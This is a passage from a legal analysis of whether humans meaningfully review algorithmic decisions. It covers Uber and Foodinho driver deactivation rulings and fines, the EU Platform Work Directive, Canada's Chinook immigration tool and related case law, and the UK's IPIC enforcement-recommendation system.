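The court treated the remaining driver, whom BDK Advokati calls plaintiff 3, differently. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, and he did not dispute this. Uber's message to him also described the behaviour that led to the decision. The court therefore found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

An interview is good evidence of meaningful human involvement because it happens before the decision takes effect, it can produce facts that the software does not have, and the driver can confirm that it took place. The lack of an interview was damaging in the other cases for the same reasons. If ERAF flags a detour, for example, the driver may be able to explain that the police had closed the road.

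The ruling does not make an interview sufficient in every case. Polish job centres interviewed everyone too, and their staff hardly ever overrode the computer. A platform could phone each driver for two minutes, read out a script and confirm every deactivation. The ruling also does not require an interview. A reviewer who compared the flagged trip with traffic records, and wrote down why the detour was unjustified, would have a decent argument for meaningful involvement without speaking to the driver. The appeal court did not have to consider either situation, because Uber had no such notes for the three drivers and nobody disputed the interview with the fourth.

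The court read the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic as covering only solely automated decisions. It therefore ordered Uber to explain its software to the three drivers whose human reviews Uber could not substantiate, but refused the request of the driver Uber had interviewed, because a human had considered his case. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on all three judgments, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human finally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

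In the other two appeals, the court granted the drivers more than the district court had. According to Metikoš, it largely granted their requests for information on matching, pricing and fraud scores. Given its narrow reading of the right, it must have considered most of those decisions solely automated and significant. It also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything, since Uber and Ola could disclose part of the information. Drivers were entitled to know which factors the systems used and, in aggregate, how much weight each one had.

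### Who had to prove what on appeal

The drivers claimed that Uber's decisions were solely automated, so under the usual rule they had to prove it. Lecture slides published on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, raise the question of whether the appeal court partly reversed the burden of proof.

The court may only have required Uber to contest the drivers' plausible account in enough detail to create a dispute worth resolving, since only Uber knew the details. Uber's general description of a protocol fell short. The practical effect is nearly the same as reversing the burden of proof, and it fits the GDPR's accountability duty. This reading also explains the difference from 2021, when the drivers had not challenged Uber's description and Uber had no need to add to it.

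WageIndicator's summary of this judgment can mislead. It sets out the "symbolic act" reasoning but then, under "Ruling", reports that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which matches the 2021 decision. BDK Advokati, Fountain Court and Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, all report that Uber lost on this point, and Metikoš confirms that the court refused only one driver's request. WageIndicator also seems to have swapped two case numbers. Metikoš cites the refusal under ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, which is the number to use when searching for the deactivation appeal.

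### The €584,000 penalty

On 5 October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber had not provided the required explanation for two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber had incurred €584,000 in penalties (146 days at €4,000 a day), and the amount would keep rising until it complied. These details come from *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

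Uber had sent the drivers more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic. It also argued again that the decisions were not automated, but the court refused to reopen that question. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its "business and revenue model". Uber maintained that specially trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts.

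By the time of the penalty case, the appeal court had already decided that Uber's software had made the decision, so the drivers needed to know how the software worked. A company in this position cannot comply by giving a better account of what the reviewer did. If Uber had better evidence of its team's work, it should have produced it in the appeal.

### The Dutch authority's fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The decision covers 2018 to 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR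 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The authority objected to three kinds of deactivation:

- temporary, when the system suspected fraud;
- temporary, when a driver's customer ratings were too low; and
- permanent, when the ratings stayed low.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports the central finding as a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Drivers without an account could not take rides or earn money through Uber, so the effect was significant. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. The published summaries do not show how much of the fine was for this failure.

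Uber disputes part of the account. In Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

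That figure covers one of the five years and one of the two grounds. It does not appear to include drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, for instance because it flagged a detour as an attempt to raise the fare. There may have been far more of them, and even a short suspension costs a full-time driver a day's or a week's income. The figure is still relevant to the size of the fine, because Uber can reasonably ask a court to compare the fine with the harm. PPC Land (2026) calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%.

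Uber also told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Their end may affect the size of the fine, but it cannot make the earlier suspensions lawful. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

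The fine and the 2023 appeal judgment conflict less than they appear to. The appeal court looked at final deactivations for fraud, which two people had at least signed off. In fraud cases, the authority looked at an earlier step, the suspension that began as soon as the software flagged possible fraud. Uber's claim that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation for fraud is compatible with both decisions, but that review came after the suspension had taken effect.

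Permanent deactivation for low ratings is different because the parties dispute a fact. The authority says software made the decision, and Uber says it did not. No legal test can settle that, so the judges will need Uber's records from the period, such as those showing who closed each account and what they opened beforehand.

The founder of PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain data, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for compensation. A Dutch foundation, WIE International, is already suing Uber over how it allocates and prices rides. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, the foundation argues that both practices breach Article 22. It seeks to represent people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since 1 December 2020.

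The economic consultancy Oxera, commissioned by the foundation, estimated that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. These figures are preliminary and come from one side, and they show about half of the Dutch drivers no worse off. Human involvement may hardly be in dispute in this case, since nobody could examine every ride offer before the app sends it. The parties are more likely to argue about whether a ride offer significantly affects a driver and whether Uber can rely on contractual necessity.

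### Foodinho's scores and messages

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian delivery company. Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence score" based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and couriers with higher scores could book working slots first. Couriers with low scores kept their accounts but might find the well-paid evening slots already taken.

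In June 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Among many other breaches, it found that the company made automated decisions about couriers, including cutting some of them off from work, without giving them a proper way to reach a human, state their view and contest the result.

In its second decision, in November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in a case concerning the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The Garante began investigating after press reports about a courier who died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in 2022. After his death, the company sent a message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante again found that the scoring system and the allocation of orders lacked the safeguards. It also ordered Foodinho to reword the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

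The case against Foodinho mainly concerned the human-review safeguard in Article 22(3), whereas the Dutch authority found that Uber had breached the prohibition itself. The two positions are consistent. Automated slot booking can be lawful if couriers have a real way to challenge it, but a platform will find it much harder to argue that letting software alone end someone's work is necessary for a contract. The message to the dead courier also shows how little a generic notice reveals about human involvement. An employee who had looked into why the courier had stopped working is unlikely to have sent it.

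### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU adopted Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, in October 2024. It is best known for presuming that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. Its rules on automated management also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

Article 10(5) is the most important of these rules here. A decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or a decision that harms them to an equivalent degree, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule has none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It also covers restrictions and suspensions, so a platform cannot let software block a driver first and have a person review the case later. Uber's automatic fraud suspensions of 2018 to 2022 would have breached it however short they were.

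Reviewing each case properly before suspending a driver could be expensive. If a platform's software flags 200 accounts overnight and each review takes five minutes, the platform needs almost 17 hours of work, or three people on six-hour shifts, to review them all. Some delays will also be dangerous, such as when a passenger reports an assault, but a platform can have someone on duty to decide urgent reports first.

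The directive does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision. If two employees confirm whatever ERAF proposes, a platform will say that they took the decision. A court would probably disagree, because the rule would otherwise achieve nothing, but the parties are likely to repeat the Amsterdam arguments about protocols, interviews and missing records under the new wording. Platforms may also dispute which decisions are equivalent to a suspension. For example, a courier's score may fall so low that the app offers almost no work, which leaves the account open but of little use.

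Several other provisions make it easier to establish what happened:

- **Oversight.** Platforms must have enough staff to oversee individual decisions and, at least every two years, must evaluate how their systems affect workers. The staff need competence, training and the authority to override the system, and the directive protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing this job.
- **Reasons.** A worker must receive written reasons for a restriction, suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can also discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it.
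- **Review.** If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a specific written answer within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if it cannot, offer compensation.
- **Evidence.** Courts and authorities must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence that it controls.

The directive's rights to reasons and review cover decisions that an automated system takes or merely supports, so they would have helped the driver whom Uber interviewed. Under the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR, he had no right to an explanation because humans were genuinely involved in the decision.

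However, the article on explanation and review does not apply to people who are also "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on reasons and complaints. A self-employed driver who serves passengers through an app may be a business user, but the requirement that a human take the decision still applies to them.

Data protection authorities will enforce the rules on automated management, with fines up to the same maximum as under the GDPR.

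### Four countries met the deadline

A directive needs national legislation, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before the deadline. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its own. Stawiska (2026) then reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that four countries had met the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

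The Netherlands is therefore among the countries that are late, as is Germany. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how the upper house of the German parliament had recently asked the government to present a draft bill before the deadline. Bronowicka and Kocher are concerned about food delivery couriers who work for a subcontractor. One company may employ such a courier while another company's app decides who can work, and each can say that the other was responsible. The directive requires member states to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection, but national law has to specify how.

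On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the CJEU, which can impose fines.

Drivers in a country that is late implementing the directive generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company, because a directive binds the state. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, which may help with vague terms such as "fair" treatment but will not usually create a new prohibition. A driver suspended by an app in Amsterdam or Berlin this month still has to rely mainly on the GDPR, with its exceptions and the dispute over what "solely" means. British drivers, who began the Amsterdam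 cases, will not get the directive's protection.

### Which conflicts are real

The table lists what each court or authority had before it. The fourth column shows which side bore the burden of proof in practice, which was not always the side that formally had it.

| Decision about drivers or couriers | Period or ruling | Evidence of human action | Who had to prove it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
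| Uber: final deactivation for fraud, four drivers | Ruling of March 2021 | Uber's description of a two-person team, which the drivers did not contest | Nobody, because the description stood | Meaningful human intervention |
| Uber: deactivation, undefended case | Ruling of 2021 | None, because Uber did not appear | Uber, by failing to defend itself | Solely automated; Uber must restore accounts |
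| Ola: automatic deductions from pay | Ruling of March 2021 | None | Drivers had to show a significant effect | Solely automated; Ola must explain |
| Uber: final deactivation for fraud, three of the four drivers | Appeal of April 2023 | Protocols and a two-person rule, with nothing on the individual cases | Uber, once the drivers contested its account | Solely automated; Uber must explain |
| Uber: final deactivation for fraud, fourth driver | Appeal of April 2023 | An interview beforehand, which the driver did not dispute | Uber, which needed only to be plausible | Real human intervention |
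| Uber: suspension for suspected fraud or low ratings, removal for persistently low ratings | 2018 to 2022; fine of August 2026 | None, according to the authority; Uber says people made the permanent decisions | The authority, with Uber accountable for its records | Prohibited; Uber has appealed |
| Foodinho: scores, slots and orders | Decisions of 2021 and 2024 | No adequate way to reach a human | Foodinho had to show that it had safeguards | Safeguards missing; two fines |

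The two Uber deactivation rulings of 2021 conflict only in their results, because each court accepted an account that nobody had challenged. The interviewed driver's case ended differently from the other three because its facts were different. The fine concerns other decisions, and Foodinho broke a different part of Article 22.

The 2021 and 2023 rulings reached different results for the same drivers, although Uber relied on the same team and protocols both times. The district court accepted a description of how decisions were supposed to be made, while the appeal court wanted to know how these particular decisions had been made. The appeal judgment carries more weight within the Netherlands, but other courts have not all taken the same approach. In the Austrian job-seeker case, the Federal Administrative Court accepted guidelines, training and controls without any override rate, but that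 system had never become compulsory. A platform that has already deactivated thousands of drivers cannot justify the lack of an override rate in the same way.

The Amsterdam courts also disagreed about whether matching and similar systems affect drivers significantly, and the question will come up again in the collective action. Metikoš identified a conflict over whether drivers can get an explanation when a human did take part in the decision. That conflict has narrowed, because the June 2026 ruling by Austria's highest administrative court is closer to the Amsterdam reading than the Austrian authority's view was.

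The useful comparison for a platform is between the two rows on the April 2023 appeal. The same team worked under the same protocols, but Uber could defend only the decision for which it could show what a person had done before the account closed. A short note would have made the other three decisions defensible too if it recorded what the reviewer had checked, how the driver had replied and why the fraud signal was right.

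## Immigration officers and tools that sort applications

Immigration departments in Canada and the UK use software to organise cases for officials who formally decide them. People who suspect that nobody really read their file have had trouble proving it. Canadian courts presume that the officer considered the whole file, so a person refused a visa has to show otherwise. In 2023, by contrast, Uber could not defend three of its deactivations because it could not show what its staff had done.

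### How an officer works with Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps applications in its Global Case Management System (GCMS). Officers must open several screens to read one file, and the screens load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. In March 2018 the department introduced Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that shows a file's main information on one screen, according to IRCC's *Processing aids*. Officers use it for visitor visa, study permit and work permit applications.

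Court documents described by Balakrishnan (2021), in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns among lawyers*, show how a file moves through the tool:

1. Chinook extracts details such as age, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from GCMS, and lists many applications on one spreadsheet.
2. An assistant can add a summary of the applicant's finances and travel history.
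3. The spreadsheet shows alerts if the file contains certain keywords or risk indicators.
4. The officer reads the entry and can open the original documents in GCMS.
5. If the officer decides to refuse, a notes generator offers a list of reasons and drafts the text, which the officer can change or ignore.
6. The decision and reasons go into GCMS, and staff delete the spreadsheet the same day.

Officers, not the software, propose the keywords and indicators. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) explains that some flag a trend or a particular concern, while others mark applications that may need a quick answer, such as those for weddings. The department keeps the specific keywords secret because disclosing them could help fraudsters, and it does not track how often they appear.

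IRCC says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. That fairly describes a spreadsheet that rearranges a file, but it describes the alerts less well, since a warning draws the officer's attention to a concern even if it does not propose a refusal. Chinook also displays notes produced by the department's separate analytics, though IRCC's examples are harmless, such as a note that the applicant is a minor.

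Chinook has increased the number of applications an office can process by up to 35%. With the same staff, a 35% increase means about 26% less time on each application. IRCC attributes the gain to less waiting for screens to load, but some immigration lawyers suspect that officers read less. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and Chinook does not record whether the officer went back to the documents in GCMS.

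### Software that can approve but not refuse

IRCC uses a separate analytics system to sort visitor-visa applications. The system began with a 2018 pilot on online applications from China, according to the department's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. The department had already used it on more than a million applications before extending it in January 2022 to every visitor-visa application from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

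The system first identifies routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. It can find these applicants eligible by itself. An officer then checks whether they are admissible, which covers things like criminal records, and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the eligibility finding. The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess both eligibility and admissibility. The system never refuses an application or recommends refusing one.

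Eligibility depends partly on whether the visitor will leave Canada on time, and doubt about this is a common ground for refusal. In a routine case, the software decides this question in the applicant's favour before an officer opens the file.

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that the division of work varies between programmes:

| Application | Who assesses eligibility? | Who makes the final decision? |
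|---|---|---|
| Electronic travel authorisation | Software, in some cases | Software approves some |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (temporary programme) | Software, in some cases | Software approves some |
| Visitor visa from abroad, routine | Software, but an officer can overturn it | Officer |
| Visitor visa from abroad, not routine | Officer | Officer |
| Study permit | Officer, after software assigns the file | Officer |

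A federal directive requires an impact assessment for tools that make or recommend decisions. The department rated the visitor-visa system as having a moderate impact. It considers that the tool that assigns study-permit applications does not need an assessment because it only distributes work. Chinook's assessment is still listed as in progress, although the department had expected to finish it in autumn 2023.

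The department's first AI strategy lists triage among "everyday" uses, which it describes as "not part of the decision-making process", according to CIC News' *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*. But it lists "flagging straightforward, low‑risk files for expedited officer decision" under AI that informs programme operations, a separate category. The visitor-visa triage consists in large part of flagging such files, so the two categories are hard to distinguish.

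### Ocran and Haghshenas

IRCC wanted a court to approve its use of Chinook and chose Abigail Ocran's case as a test, according to Christian (2022) in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, but it never got that approval.

Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, had a place on a business course in Calgary, and her uncle there had agreed to pay for it. In December 2020 an officer at the Canadian consulate in Shanghai refused her a study permit. The officer's notes cited her "strong family ties in Canada", meaning the uncle, but described her funding as coming entirely from a "third party". Her lawyer argued that the officer could not have read the file properly.

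In *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), a Federal Court judge upheld the refusal of Ocran's study permit. He read "third party" to mean only that she would not be paying for herself. He accepted that the officer had not explained why her study plan was unreasonable, but he thought her account of her career goals was vague and did not think the omission was serious enough to overturn the decision. The department had filed an affidavit explaining why the Chinook spreadsheet was missing from the court record. The judge left that issue for another case, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, a summary by immigration lawyers.

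Majid Haghshenas was refused a work permit to start an elevator business. He argued that artificial intelligence had produced the refusal, and that no such decision could be reasonable until the department explained how the software affected outcomes. The Federal Court rejected both arguments in *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). The evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision, so the judge considered only whether it was reasonable and the procedure was fair. He wrote that doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

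Under Canadian law, a decision is reasonable if its reasons are coherent and fit the facts and the law. The court does not reweigh the evidence, and if it finds the decision unreasonable, it normally sends the application to another officer. A program's influence on the result matters only if it shows in the reasons or made the procedure unfair.

The officer's notes on Haghshenas are decent evidence that somebody read his business plan, because they record that the proposed salary for an engineer was below the provincial average and that the plan had no budget for warehouse space. The judge could have relied on those details and left open what should happen when the notes lack such details. He made a broader statement instead, and the department cites the case to argue that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant.

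The judge also wrote that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but IRCC says this is wrong. If IRCC is right, the applicant and the judge were both mistaken about how the technology was used when the court dismissed the argument about it.

### Refusals that judges set aside

Later applicants have won cases in which officers used Chinook, but they won because of flaws in the officers' reasons, not because of the tool. Karas and Asadi's July 2026 survey of the case law, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describes two examples from 2023. In *Safarian*, the notes were mostly boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond held that standard wording is acceptable if the court can still see that the officer considered the facts, but found these reasons illogical. In *Khosravi*, the applicant had explained her change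 of career in detail and the officer had barely responded. The same judge set that refusal aside too, and warned that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

Standard wording is easy to find in the judgments. The notes on Haghshenas and those in a 2024 case brought by Fatemah Mehrara both contain the fragment "Weighing the factors in this application." with the same misplaced full stop, followed by the same sentence about leaving Canada. The officers evidently used the same template. That does not prove that either skipped the file, and the Haghshenas notes suggest that the officer in that case read it.

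In November 2025, Justice Grammond of the Federal Court dismissed *Juarez Lopez v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025). Ana Karen Juárez Lopez, who had two degrees and worked in logistics, wanted to study personal fitness training. She pointed out that the officer's reasons and the note about Chinook had the same time stamp in GCMS. The judge replied that the time stamp did not show how long the officer had spent on the application. He distinguished *Khosravi* because Juárez had explained her plans only vaguely.

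One judge decided all three cases, so the different results probably reflect the applications more than the judge's views on software. When an applicant submits detailed evidence, the court can compare it with the officer's reasons, and any mismatch suggests that the officer did not read the evidence. If an applicant submits two vague paragraphs, a refusal can look reasonable however little time the officer spent on the file.

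The Federal Court was still setting aside poorly reasoned refusals in 2026. In *Bista*, it sent a Nepalese woman's study-permit application back to the department and refused to let the minister's lawyers fill gaps in the officer's reasoning (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister’s counsel can’t replace visa officer’s*). This protects applicants from explanations invented after the decision. But Karas and Asadi conclude that the court has never held that using Chinook is in itself unfair or unreasonable.

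### The presumption and the deleted records

In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Mehrara asked the Federal Court to stop presuming, in any case involving Chinook, that the officer had considered all the evidence. She had run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic and wanted to study management in Canada before opening another. An officer refused her application because the officer did not see a "logical progression" in her plans.

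Justice Battista refused to drop the presumption, reasoning that officers would otherwise have to list and analyse every piece of evidence. He added that the presumption should not be difficult to rebut where the evidence is important, because an applicant can point out that the reasons do not mention it. Mehrara succeeded on this basis. The officer had not explained why her detailed study plan was unconvincing, so the judge set aside the officer's refusal.

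The judge rejected her other evidence about the officer's work. Her lawyers had calculated how little time the officer had for each application, but he found that the figure rested on untested assumptions that the department disputed. They also complained that the department had not kept the officer's working notes or the Chinook spreadsheet. He compared the working notes to reminders on a sticky note, which the final reasons replace, and found that everything else in the spreadsheet was also in GCMS.

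The judge was more concerned about risk indicators. According to the evidence, an analytics tool searches past applications for patterns linked to outcomes such as fraud, then scans new applications for matches. A specialist officer decides whether to investigate and passes the results to the officer handling the application. The evidence also described a barrier and an anti-bias check between this tool and the indicators in Chinook. No indicator appeared on Mehrara's file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were, so the judge concluded that they had played no part in the decision. But he warned that the record might be incomplete in a case that did involve an indicator, and that deleting all the material daily "may not reflect best practice".

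The presumption works tolerably well for someone like Mehrara but badly for an applicant whose refusal looks plausible on paper. The best evidence that such a refusal got only a cursory review would be the time spent, the documents opened and the alerts displayed. The department disputes estimates of the time spent, does not record which documents were opened, and deletes the spreadsheet that showed the alerts. Gaps of this kind counted against Uber in Amsterdam, but in Canada they usually count against the applicant, so the department has little to lose in court by keeping fewer records.

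Since July 2025, IRCC has sent officers' decision notes with some refusal letters, according to its *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025). Applicants can then spot mismatches between the notes and their evidence sooner, but the notes contain only what the officer chose to write.

### The UK's traffic lights and IPIC

The UK Home Office used to sort visa applications with a streaming tool that gave each one a red, amber or green risk rating, based partly on nationality. It withdrew the tool in August 2020 in response to a legal challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a campaign group. Because the department withdrew the tool before a hearing, no court decided whether an official who signed the refusal of a red-rated application had made the decision independently.

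The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which deals with people already in the country. Its recommendations help officials decide whether to detain people, remove them or offer them voluntary return, according to Wilson Solicitors, a firm that gave evidence against the tool. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that IPIC covers both children and adults and has operated since 2019–2020.

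The Home Office described the process to the ICO during a dispute over a freedom of information request. A business rule searches a wide pool of records for people who meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool then lists the cases in order. A member of staff accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

Training materials obtained by Privacy International, a campaign group, show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one. Rejecting one also involves ticking boxes about the reasons, according to EIN, an immigration law website. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring. According to Computer Weekly, its submission argued that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers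 to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

The government replies that an official reviews every recommendation and that there are no targets for acceptance or rejection. It also told the ICO that IPIC does no profiling and is not an automated decision-making tool. The lack of targets spares caseworkers a direct source of pressure, but they still have an incentive to choose the option that needs no explanation. The same incentive discouraged Polish counsellors from changing profiles.

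The one-sided duty also means that the Home Office will have written reasons when an official decided against enforcement action, but none from this stage when an official agreed to it. This gap may do little harm if a second official later considers detention afresh and records their reasons. But if the first official's agreement effectively settles the matter, the Home Office would struggle to prove that anyone had considered the case.

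Outsiders cannot easily examine the rules. In November 2024, the ICO (2024) allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of them because disclosure could harm immigration control. A migrant might therefore learn that an official accepted a recommendation but not what triggered it.

### When an official fetters their discretion

Data protection law is only one way to challenge such a decision. Even if an official's involvement is meaningful enough to take a case outside the rules on automated decisions, English public law requires the official to use the discretion Parliament granted. An official "fetters" that discretion by treating a policy or instruction as binding when the law calls for a judgement on the individual case. Treating a software recommendation as binding could have the same effect.

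The disclosed materials allow caseworkers to reject IPIC recommendations, so a claimant alleging fettering would have to show that caseworkers were not free to do so in practice, perhaps with figures showing that a team had rejected none in a year or with testimony about reprimands. A claimant would have a strong case if a manual told caseworkers to accept every recommendation unless the person had died or left the country, because a caseworker who followed it could not consider, for example, that the person was caring for a sick child.

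The doctrine fits less well when a caseworker knows they can reject a recommendation but doesn't bother to read the file. Nobody has bound them to the result, so the better complaint is that they ignored relevant facts or never exercised their discretion at all.

Mehrara also argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. She relied on the department's failure to produce user manuals, similarities between the officer's affidavit and another officer's, and the estimate of reading time. The judge called the argument speculative. None of this evidence concerned a rule or pressure that could have stopped the officer from granting the permit. A menu of ready-made refusal reasons might have supported the argument better if officers had to choose from it, but they can write their own reasons.

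### What the official knew about the system

Public authorities must also find out enough to make a rational decision. This is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case in which the education secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools. The newly elected council wanted to keep the schools, which meant selecting pupils within a few months, and teachers had threatened not to help. The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils without their help.

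Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority's duty to make reasonable inquiries should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the individual case. The extent of those inquiries would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. An official who detains someone because of a recommendation may know a great deal about that person and still lack a basis for trusting the recommendation.

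The obstacle is the standard of review. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides how much to investigate, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where a system threatens fundamental rights.

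Huq would keep the existing standard. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability can become so central that deciding without it is irrational. Courts are more likely to accept this argument than Craig's because it requires no new test. A claimant would still find it hard to win against an authority that had tested its system, even poorly.

On this argument, the more independently Home Office officials assess each case, the less they need to know about IPIC. If they usually accept its recommendations, the department cannot rely on their independence and should be able to show how often the recommendations are wrong. In either case, it needs figures on acceptances and errors. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the Tameside duty can help people challenge public bodies that fail to collect such systemic information.

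It is less clear who has to make the inquiries. Having every caseworker investigate the software would be wasteful, and the authority could reasonably test it once and update the results. But the authority would need to tell caseworkers about known weaknesses, because a validation report that only managers see does not help a caseworker decide whether to doubt a particular recommendation. On that view, it was acceptable for the Canadian officer not to know what Chinook's risk indicators were only because none appeared on the file.

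Immigration may be a good area for testing Huq's argument. In the immigration case *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a more recent case suggesting that, in certain detention decisions, the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry than previously thought. That policy concerns vulnerable adults, not software, but a court that expects careful inquiry before detention might also ask about a tool that helped select the person.

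### Does sorting decide?

Both governments maintain that their tools only organise work and that officials make the decisions. This is partly true, since an official can still grant a visa to someone in the slow queue or reject an IPIC recommendation. But the SCHUFA ruling showed that an earlier step can count as the decision if the official's later choice hardly ever changes the result. Differences between the queues are the best evidence of whether that happens.

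The queues for Canadian visitor visas differ most clearly in how closely officers examine applicants. Routine applicants skip an officer's full assessment of whether they will leave on time. Other applicants must persuade an officer that they will, and courts seldom overturn the officer's judgement. The system does not refuse these applicants, but it leaves them open to refusal on a ground that it removes for routine ones.

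This advantage can also persist, because a past approval is one factor that can make an application routine. If an officer wrongly refuses a first-time visitor, that person has no past approval next time and may face the full assessment again. A British nationality rating would have had a similar effect if earlier refusals had raised the risk score of later applicants from the same country.

Processing time differs too. IRCC found that officers could assess routine applications 87% faster with the system. If a full assessment took 20 minutes, a routine one would take less than 3. For someone trying to get to a funeral, a slow answer may be as bad as a refusal. For most visitors, the delay matters less than how the officer uses the extra time, since a longer review could uncover a missing document that helps the applicant or a doubt that leads to refusal.

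Published refusal rates do not separate applications processed with Chinook from those processed without it. According to figures in the Ocran case, IRCC refused 31% of study-permit applications in 2016, 33% in 2017, 34% in 2018, 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. Ocran's lawyer blamed the increase on Chinook, which officers began using in March 2018. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but the rate rose by only one percentage point that year, overseas study-permit applications had more than tripled between 2011 and 2019, and the pandemic disrupted 2020. A fair comparison would need similar applications that officers processed with and without Chinook over the same months.

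Even refusal rates for each queue would be hard to interpret, because a good sorting tool puts weaker applications in the slower queue. Suppose an office refuses 1% of routine applications and 30% of complex ones. It could take 200 routine applications at random, remove any sign of how the software had classified them, and give them to officers for a full assessment. If the officers refused 16, or 8%, the queue would account for about 7 points of the 29-point gap, and differences between the applications for the other 22. Roughly 70 of every 1,000 routine applicants would then have received visas because of the sorting.

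The Home Office could run a similar test on IPIC. It could add records that the rules had not selected to a caseworker's list and count how often the caseworker judged enforcement action appropriate, without acting on those judgments. If caseworkers accepted these records almost as often as the genuine recommendations, their review would add very little.

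## Qualified staff in content moderation appeals

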